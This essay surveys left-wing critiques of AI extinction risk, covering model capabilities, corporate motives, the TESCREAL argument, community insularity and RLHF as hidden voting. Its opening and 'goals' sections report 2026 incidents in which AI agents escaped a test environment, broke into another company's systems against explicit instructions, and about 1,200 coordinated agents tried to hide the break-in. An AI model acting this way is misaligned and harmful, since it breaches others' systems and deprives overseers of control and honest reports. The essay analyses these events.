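In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic and Meta soon admitted to similar incidents. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

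Writers on the left immediately disagreed about what to make of this. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about workers and technology, took a tactical view in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), telling readers that AI will not exterminate the human race but that the idea might help the movement against big technology companies. Futrelle (2026) was much more alarmed in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article for The Nation. He compared the disclosures to cockroaches, because seeing one probably means an infestation. He relied on a late August report by outside researchers whom OpenAI had brought in. Their findings made the first incident look much worse, since about 1,200 agents had coordinated the break-in and then tried to hide it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

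Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" in a post on X. His essay for Jacobin on 16 September, which the website Africa Is a Country reprinted as *The extinction pitch* (2026), is more careful. He says he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. His concern is how companies use such beliefs. He says they treat the risk as the reason to build, on the grounds that if conscientious people do not develop the technology with proper constraints, worse people will develop it without constraints. He adds that talk of apocalypse has not hurt the companies' valuations, and cites a figure of $965 billion for Anthropic.

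Leigh Phillips's reply quotes the post on X rather than the essay. He wrote it just after Bernie Sanders backed a bill to ban superintelligence, which Phillips thought many on the left were dismissing too quickly. He grants that suspicion is reasonable after so much money and excitement went into cryptocurrency and Zuckerberg's Metaverse. He also recalls failed predictions of doom, from the Y2K bug to the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. But he writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is that wolves are real and false alarms stop people from listening. He wants to confront the danger through organised labour and state regulation together, and he does not ask readers to believe extinction is especially likely.

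Jacobin had no single line on the question. Garrison Lovely recalls in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* that the magazine had put the subject on its cover, and its *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) called AI a source of major threats. Both articles make it hard to accept Dan Kagan-Kans's charge, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, that the left has largely refused to engage. Nathan Robinson, who edits Current Affairs, asked on X by what mechanism AI would kill literally everyone. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asked why ruthless private companies should have such power over the human future, a question that applies whether or not they bring about extinction.

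### What the systems can do

Recent results contradict the claim that AI cannot do much. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is for computers to find even approximately good solutions, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model that refutes two standard assumptions about the minimum time certain basic computations take. Outside mathematics, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

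Bender, Gebru and colleagues explained the models' apparent successes by arguing that a human reader may find sense in a text that has none. That cannot explain the models' success in writing proofs that Lean accepts, because Lean is a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof without reading sense into it.

A defender of the parrot thesis can reasonably reply that formal proof is the manipulation of form according to rules, which is just what the thesis says these systems do. That may save the claim that they lack understanding, but only by separating it from any claim about their ability. If a system can settle a famous conjecture by manipulating form, its lack of understanding sets no obvious limit on what else it can do, and the extinction argument is about what machines can do. The premise that models learn from text alone is also out of date. It was roughly true in 2021, but developers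 now also reward models when their code runs or their answer is correct, which ties the words to results.

The same models still perform very unevenly across tasks. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The research group Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

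The question Raji and colleagues raised, whether a given product works in a given office, has therefore held up better than the parrot thesis. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't answer it, and the industry that produced the proofs also produced the chatbot that falsely reported nuclear components on a Chinese ship. Marcetic warns in Jacobin that exaggerated claims encourage people to use AI in war and medicine before it is ready, and that those who know least about AI are most likely to accept its errors. LPE Project's *The real AI threat is the bubble not the apocalypse* describes another harm. Employers use the threat of replacement to extract harder work for lower pay, and some that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them.

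These failures do not, however, establish a limit on what AI will be able to do. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent was up from 23 per cent in March. A critic who says that AI does not work today may be right about a particular product, but the safety community's forecast is about later systems.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the hype argument comes from the left. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* mocks the "AI debunkers" for whom the technology is "a nothingburger with extra cheese". Blix, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, points out that calling something hype is a technical claim about what is feasible, and argues that ending the hype would solve hardly any problems because they come from the political projects that AI serves. For critics of automated management, this means that objecting to who controls the software is more durable than objecting to its failures, since the latter objection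 weakens as the software improves.

### Who gains from the warnings

In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the danger that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" manufacturers exist. The comparison makes AI companies that warn about their own products look absurd. It also makes the theory that the warnings are meant to sell those products look odd, since no carmaker would expect to sell more trucks that way. Seymour himself begins by calling it a strange publicity gambit, then argues that a machine able to destroy everyone sounds like a machine worth any investment. That is possible, but Anthropic's valuation does not show it. Investors may be paying for software that does a day's work, and may regard the warnings as a nuisance.

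If the sales theory is right, the companies would issue these warnings whether or not the danger were real. A warning would then be equally likely in a dangerous world and a safe one, so hearing it should leave a listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. To argue that the warnings should lower that estimate, a critic would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear, and neither Seymour nor Bender and Hanna have shown that.

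A speaker's motives still affect how far their testimony can be trusted. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent came with no calculation that outsiders could check, so they have to consider who is speaking. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, where he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. But a rule that discounts insiders must also discount the reassuring ones, such as Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the founders of modern AI, who runs a company worth $3 billion.

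*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) collects warnings from people who had no product to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. He also cites people who were willing to lose money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Finally, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed the risk with Yudkowsky. Amodei had no AI company at the time and did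 not work in technology.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The survey question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the results don't show how many respondents feared extinction alone. Academics who hold no shares in AI companies still gain grants and standing when their field seems important. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI. The 2013 conversation is harder to explain as advertising, because the company it would have promoted did not exist yet.

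Phillips cites sources from outside the field. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could endanger the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks as well as cyberattacks. Neither gains when AI shares rise. But a threat to banks is much less severe than a threat to the human species, so Bailey's warning supports the claim that AI is seriously dangerous but not Hubinger's number.

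Alexander's evidence refutes the theory of a plot, which was roughly the theory in Seymour's post on X, but it mostly doesn't affect the argument of the essay. A belief can be sincere and still useful to an employer, and Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) had already described hype as a structural part of an economy that runs on venture capital, which requires no conspiracy. Seymour is most persuasive when he describes how fear comes to justify building AI. Yet that criticism is strongest if the fear is justified, because racing towards a real danger is reckless with everybody's lives, as Coxon said, while racing towards an imaginary one is only foolish.

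### Goals and goal-like behaviour

Seymour's most original argument is that the fear of AI depends on confusing two senses of "goal". He writes in Jacobin that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat has. He describes it as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life and no persistence over time. Researchers who speak of its goals are adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Seymour accepts this as shorthand for a regularity in the output. But he says Bostrom's argument requires goals to be real causes, because they have to produce further goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources.

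The thermostat is an awkward example for him because it shows that a description in terms of purpose can identify a real cause. A thermostat's setting is a physical state of the device, and when someone turns it up, the boiler lights. The room gets warm whether an engineer describes that state as a goal or as the position of a switch.

Producing the further goals does not require a mind either. A chess program has no wish to live, but it guards its king and will give up a pawn to save its queen because it finds those moves when it searches for ways to win. The fourth step in Häggström's version of the extinction argument works the same way, with self-preservation and resources in place of the king and queen.

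In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal could work out the concept of domination by itself and make it its ultimate purpose. Even if that is right, domination in Bostrom's argument is only a means to some other goal. Grba summarises Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as locating the danger in crude optimisation without any will to power, and accepts as plausible that engineers could hand critical tasks to systems they cannot adequately control.

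Seymour's argument about persistence is stronger, since a model on its own answers and stops. But companies now sell models inside software that returns the results of each action to the model and lets it continue, and Seymour describes such software himself. A plan that the model writes down at one step becomes part of its input at the next. Changing the plan would change the later actions, so it is fair to say that the plan helps cause them.

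Accounts of the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents broke into companies, differ largely in their choice of words. "Nothing went rogue," writes Seymour, because the models did what people had instructed them to do. He takes this reading from Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (2026), which appeared a month before the outside investigators reported. According to Phillips, the agents defied explicit directions not to go online. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the agents pursued the task people had set by means people had forbidden. They didn't need an alien purpose to do so, and the safety community's argument never required one. Futrelle remarks that AI agents cannot feel excitement but "certainly can act as though they do".

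In 1890, William James distinguished things that only push against an obstacle from those that look for a way round it. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card in their way for as long as it stays there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for another route. A thermostat is like the filings, since it does not look for firewood when the boiler breaks. The agents found a way round their obstacle, which makes them dangerous in a way a thermostat is not, whatever one concludes about their inner life.

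It does not make them capable of ending the human race. For that, goal-like behaviour would have to persist over long periods, in unfamiliar situations and against people who were trying to stop it. Experiments would have to settle whether it will, and Seymour would have a better case if he argued that it won't. The July agents showed no superhuman intelligence, by Futrelle's account, and they left behind tens of thousands of messages from which the investigators learned in detail what they had done. Cotra fears that later agents will be better at hiding what they have done.

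## Does AI safety rest on a suspect ideology and a closed community?

Some critics focus on the people who worry that AI agents will learn to hide what they do, rather than on the agents. They ask which movements these people's ideas come from, who pays them and whom they listen to. Claims about the origins of the ideas need different evidence from claims about how closed the community is, because a community's openness doesn't determine whether the ideas it inherited are sound.

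### The TESCREAL bundle

The best-known attack on the intellectual origins of AI safety is Gebru and Torres's article "The TESCREAL bundle", published in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. Torres, a philosopher, had spent ten years in the movement the article criticises and had worked on AI safety. The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres recalls that everyone they wrote about needed a string of labels. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared an office for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

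The table follows a digest of the article by Globaia, a group that makes scientific visualisations.

| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Word popularised in 1957; movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon cause a rupture in history | Word from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller, 2005 |
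| Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Oxford, late 2010s |

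Gebru and Torres's argument goes from Victorian biology to today's AI companies:

1. Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him wanted to improve the "human stock". They hoped to get people with traits they valued to have more children and to stop the "unfit" from having any. This would have taken many generations.
2. Transhumanism grew out of eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. If breeding could perfect humanity, its supporters asked, why not go beyond humanity altogether? Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to do this within one generation and by private choice. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics.
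3. The other six movements have roots in transhumanism or share its members.
4. People from these movements founded and funded the leading AI companies and made general AI their goal. The effort to build it therefore has its roots in eugenics, and eugenic attitudes persist in it.

The third step needs the most evidence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres find four properties common to the bundle's movements. The movements share a history and have overlapping membership. They expect either paradise or apocalypse. Their members often hold discriminatory attitudes, which the article illustrates with statements by leading figures and with a preoccupation with IQ. The movements also have great influence, thanks to tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires.

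For the fourth step, Gebru and Torres point to Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wanted to build a "transhuman" version of it. Their claim is about the origin of the goal, and they accept that many people who work on general AI do not hold these views or have never heard of them. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast that Hendrix (2024) recorded with several contributors to the special issue, Torres says that the profit motive is enough to explain an oil company but is at most half of the explanation for an AI company. Two of DeepMind's three founders had been involved in these circles long before they started the firm, and Google bought it only later.

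### Does the bundle hold together?

Ozy Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan begins by granting that the label is useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

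Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism.

In their conversation for Truthdig, Gebru and Torres come close to conceding that no single doctrine unites the seven "TESCREAL" movements. Gebru says the last few movements in the acronym need not be transhumanist, and suggests that all seven want to maximise some quantity of good. Torres answers that utilitarianism has been hugely influential, but that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. That leaves no doctrine that all seven require, though they do share a history, many prominent people and a set of donors. "TESCREAL" therefore works as the name of a social milieu, but it is a poor guide to what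 any particular member believes.

The TESCREAL label is an even poorer guide to what the people it describes want done. Torres argues that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine the same future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone on the way. That may be true, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to permit the next model. Andreessen, who once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile (Torres 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*), is not an ally of the AI safety community.

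Torres also worries that people who believe in a future paradise will do anything to reach it. Brennan replies that moral philosophers ask repugnant questions as part of their job and rarely act on the answers. The conduct Torres objects to is mostly fundraising, lobbying and advice on talking to journalists. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX fits Torres's worry better, but Brennan points out that effective altruists condemned it.

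Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which Brennan considers high enough that a longtermist should think seriously about grounding every aeroplane for a while. Longtermists don't campaign for this, Brennan argues, because they think AI is even more dangerous. Whether someone worries about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

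I think this goes a little too far, because what counts as a catastrophe depends on philosophy. Brennan also responds more to Torres's other writings than to the 2024 article, and spends many paragraphs on Torres's calls to halt technological innovation. Gebru and Torres end that article with a much milder request, for AI systems with a defined purpose.

Not everyone on the left regards transhumanism as an enemy. James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, both Marxist scholars of AI, deny that Marxism and transhumanism must be opposed. Marxist theory of AI starts from capital, so Marxists also have reason to doubt Torres's claim, in Hendrix's podcast, that nobody would be talking about general AI now without these ideologies. Torres says in the same conversation that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions because they expected to make billions. Ideology may well explain why a few people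 started AI companies, but it does much less to explain why those companies grew so large.

### What ancestry can show

An idea's origin counts against it only if something objectionable in the origin is still part of the idea. This is true even if the line from Galton to DeepMind is exactly as Gebru and Torres draw it. Galton also gave statistics the idea of correlation, and Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, midway through his term at the Eugenics Society. People don't think worse of correlation or wildlife conservation because of these origins.

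Some of it did survive in the community. Globaia's digest gives two examples. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than the intelligent. The Centre for Effective Altruism also once tested a way of scoring people by their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer, people gained points only for an IQ above 120 and lost points for an IQ of 100. Work on AI scored highest, while work on poverty or climate scored low. Both examples are fair grounds for distrusting the community's judgement of people. But neither is part of the extinction argument as Häggström sets it out. In his version, intelligence means whatever a machine would need to take over the world, and the argument does not depend on ranking people.

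A critic could argue that ancestry also matters because a fear people learned from their movement is, like a company's sales pitch, weak evidence of danger. That is a good reason to discount testimony from people raised in the milieu. But the worry is older than most of the milieu. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned of "the dominance of the machine". Outsiders have also come to share it. Torres remembers how hard it once was to interest Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, in superintelligence. Gebru says that neither had belonged to the bundle. She attributes such conversions to the pull of a "secular religion", but another explanation is that AI had become much more capable in the meantime.

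Gebru and Torres's best argument, which does not depend on ancestry, is that engineers can test a product only if they know what it is for, as Jaiswal summarises it. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, gives the example of a program for diagnosing disease. Its makers can say which patients it will examine and how many mistakes are acceptable, and then count the mistakes. Engineers cannot write a comparable test for a system that is supposed to do everything. Researchers can still test a general system for a particular danger, such as whether it will help someone build a weapon, but they learn little from a pass about the dangers nobody thought of. The agents that escaped an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 illustrate this well. Many safety researchers would accept this whole argument, and campaigners against superintelligence rely on something like it, so it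 is odd to find it in an article that treats talk of AI safety mainly as a way for companies to escape accountability.

### Who defines a catastrophe?

Three years before the TESCREAL article, two researchers inside the field had made a narrower and more careful version of the ideological objection. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They described the approach by its beliefs instead of its family tree, and found three:

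- Transhumanism: there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living.
- Total utilitarianism: the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live.
- Strong longtermism: in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp say that the most widely read publications draw on many elements of the approach, though not every publication explicitly supports all of them. They show how these beliefs affect the field's definitions, such as Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes. The list includes a failure to reach "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation has as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. A nuclear war that killed everyone would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and so would a billion years in which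 people lived sustainably and as equals but made no major technological progress. Most people would not think of these as the same kind of disaster.

Torres draws a harsher conclusion from the same definitions. On Hendrix's podcast they point out that longtermists use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, so our species could disappear without that counting as human extinction. Metcalf adds there that for such people existential risk *is* humans continuing to exist. That is an unfair description of the AI safety community, most of whom are trying to prevent machines from killing the people now alive, but it is a reasonable worry about the definition.

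Cremer and Kemp also cite some evidence that the approach is a minority view. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on one such view alone is risky when the subject is everybody's future.

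They propose separating the study of what could kill everyone from the study of which futures are worth having. Extinction would be bad under nearly every moral theory, so scientists can estimate its likelihood without settling what humanity's potential is. This separation also answers much of the TESCREAL objection, because someone can reject every vision of a posthuman future in space and still want to know whether AI might kill them.

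Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the community's position on AI policy has dated, largely because the community changed. They complained that Ord, in *The Precipice*, rated AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years and then recommended more research on aligned general AI, without mentioning a moratorium. The same field was willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected that it treated AI differently because it wanted AI, which was central to its techno-utopian vision, while experiments on viruses were not. Since then the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause and then for a prohibition, though many safety researchers have kept working at the companies that would have to stop.

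### The money and the critics

Cremer and Kemp's other charge was that a small elite controlled the field. Most of its researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires supplied an unusual share of the money. In December 2021 the two added up the grants that Open Philanthropy had listed to date:

| Purpose | Total, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
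| Potential risks from AI (not all existential) | 196 |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 99 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 37 |

Open Philanthropy had also given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and more than $14 million to Bostrom's institute. If the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cite from 2023 covers the same kinds of grant, the total for AI rose by roughly 70 per cent in about two years.

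The paper's reception itself became evidence about how closed the community was. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the effective altruism forum, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper she and her co-author had ever written. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. According to a later post, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, Cremer proposed many reforms, including breaking up the movement's big funding bodies, relying less on technology billionaires, protecting whistle-blowers and opening the leaders' forum to view. FTX collapsed less than a year after the paper appeared.

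Other effective altruists replied that their movement is unusually open to criticism, and asked for examples of people who had suffered for criticizing it. Its critics answered that frightened people do not publish, so there would be few public examples. Their claim is therefore hard to test, though Cremer's account is first-hand. Cremer and Kemp's paper became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024, and the summary introducing it repeats the charge that the approach suits elites who are adding to the risk.

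### How the community reproduces itself

The most systematic outside study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology policy, and colleagues. First Monday published it in the same special issue as the TESCREAL article. Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods for producing knowledge, and examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

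Ahmed and colleagues' central finding is that building the community and producing its knowledge are parts of one process. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted to the same forums. She now belongs to both the community that produces the arguments and the industry they concern. The researchers argue that members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations in this way, and so keep influencing how everyone else discusses AI.

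Money also brings in outsiders. FTX's Future Fund greatly increased the community's resources in 2022. Ahmed says on Hendrix's podcast that some of its grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester, and that the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant. She had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community still grew. Metcalf adds that non-profits connected with effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

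When Ahmed presented the work at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the field had a culture of disclosure, like the one that requires scientists to declare tobacco funding. Ahmed says she found the opposite, including forum posts that advised people not to mention a link to effective altruism. This lack of disclosure is the most damaging problem in her account and the easiest to fix.

The comparison with tobacco needs some care, though. Cigarette companies paid for research because they wanted it to show that smoking was safe, whereas a philanthropist who fears AI is more likely to welcome results that make it look dangerous. One who owns shares in an AI company might prefer results suggesting that the danger is serious but that a responsible company can manage it. Readers need disclosure of these interests to know which bias to expect.

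Being closed does weaken some of the community's evidence. People persuaded by the arguments tend to join and the unpersuaded tend to leave, so agreement among those who remain is partly a result of who joined and who left. A hundred forecasts by people who read the same forum are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Proofs, experiments and records of what an AI agent did are affected much less, because outsiders can check them.

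Ahmed and colleagues did not compare this community with any other, so they cannot show that it is more closed than most. The special issue they published in has a rather similar history. Burrell told Hendrix that she had collected papers on power that were struggling to get published, and that the authors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf was proud of this "supportive" process because earlier reviewers had warned several authors against naming power. In *Naming power*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) blame the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists for what computer scientists can and cannot publish. They may be right, but people on LessWrong also built their own institutions when most academics did not take them seriously. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's article there, the post drew three comments, and the only criticism was that the paragraphs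 were too long and the main point was hard to find.

### Criticism from within

Safety writers now make many of the structural criticisms themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader who agreed added that the field's appeals still rest on abstract calculations about billions of future lives, with few human stories. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the community for raising the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear into political action.

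The LessWrong post *Why field builders need more skin in the game* criticizes recruitment. A newcomer can reason that they will double their impact by persuading two more people to join. The post calls this the "pyramid scheme argument" because if everybody followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both began among people who worried about the risk from AI, and Gebru told Truthdig's audience that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors in these circles, most of it from Bankman-Fried. Gebru takes this funding as a reason to doubt the warnings, while Williams objects to the ties because, as his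 title indicates, he thinks the industry needs to be stopped.

Williams also accuses effective altruism of being too open to handing the future to AI. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Torres made much the same accusation in 2024, and many safety researchers dismissed it along with the acronym. The accusation is about what some people at the companies want now, so regardless of what Julian Huxley believed in 1957, it can be checked against what they write and build.

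## Whose values would an aligned AI serve?

AI companies build many moral and political judgements into their models. A chatbot that millions of people ask about strikes, abortion or their landlord has to respond somehow, and its training largely determines how. The usual definition of alignment does not specify whose goals or values the system should pursue. Left critics object that the field treats this political question as an engineering one. The usual training method is a good test of the objection, because engineers who use it settle disagreements between people and may not notice that they are doing so.

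### How a reward model settles a disagreement

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe as a hidden system of voting:

1. Human raters read a prompt and two answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a program that gives any answer a single score.
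3. Engineers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and rises towards 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Engineers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

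In an invented example, a worker asks a chatbot whether to cross a picket line. Answer A lists considerations on each side without giving advice, while answer B advises the worker not to cross. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. The formula fits these votes when A's score exceeds B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The reward model now rates A slightly higher, but it does not record that 40 people think differently about strikes. The gap would have been the same if all 100 had shared one view and merely found the answers hard to tell apart.

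The third step can magnify this small lead. If the language model at first gave the two answers equally often, ideal training would leave it giving A and B in the ratio 1.5^β to 1, where β is a number engineers choose to set how strongly training favours high scores.

| β | Model gives answer A | Model gives answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

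Engineers treat β as a limit on how far the model drifts, but in this case it also determines how often anyone will hear the minority's advice.

The votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose each of the 60 thinks A is one point better, and each of the 40 thinks B is three points better. B is then worth more in total, by 120 points to 60, but the votes are still 60 to 40 for A.

The hidden voting rule matters more when there is a third answer, C, which sets out both sides and suggests talking to the strikers before deciding. The 60 rank the answers A, C, B, and the 40 rank them C, B, A. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their average share of the vote against randomly drawn rivals, a rule known as the Borda count. Many developers, however, first reduce each comparison to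 the majority's choice, and the method then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win.

| Answer | Average share of votes against the other two | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 1 |

C wins under the first rule and A wins under the second, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Adding paraphrases can also change the winner. If the raters also saw three rewordings of C and split evenly between the versions, C's average would fall to 58 per cent and A would win under both rules. Unlike an election official, an engineer who changed the winner this way while cleaning a data set would not have to explain it in public.

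### The charge that alignment hides its politics

Alignment researchers seldom say whose preferences they are counting. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cited any of four influential papers on training models from human feedback. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic, and two people read each one. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. In 91 per cent, the researchers named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters.

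The 82 per cent figure partly reflects the sample, since all four starting papers are about learning from preferences. The other figures are more informative, though the readers agreed only 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper said whose values it meant, which is modestly better than chance when most papers get the same answer. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", a 2022 OpenAI paper and one of the four starting papers, is unusually frank in saying that its procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

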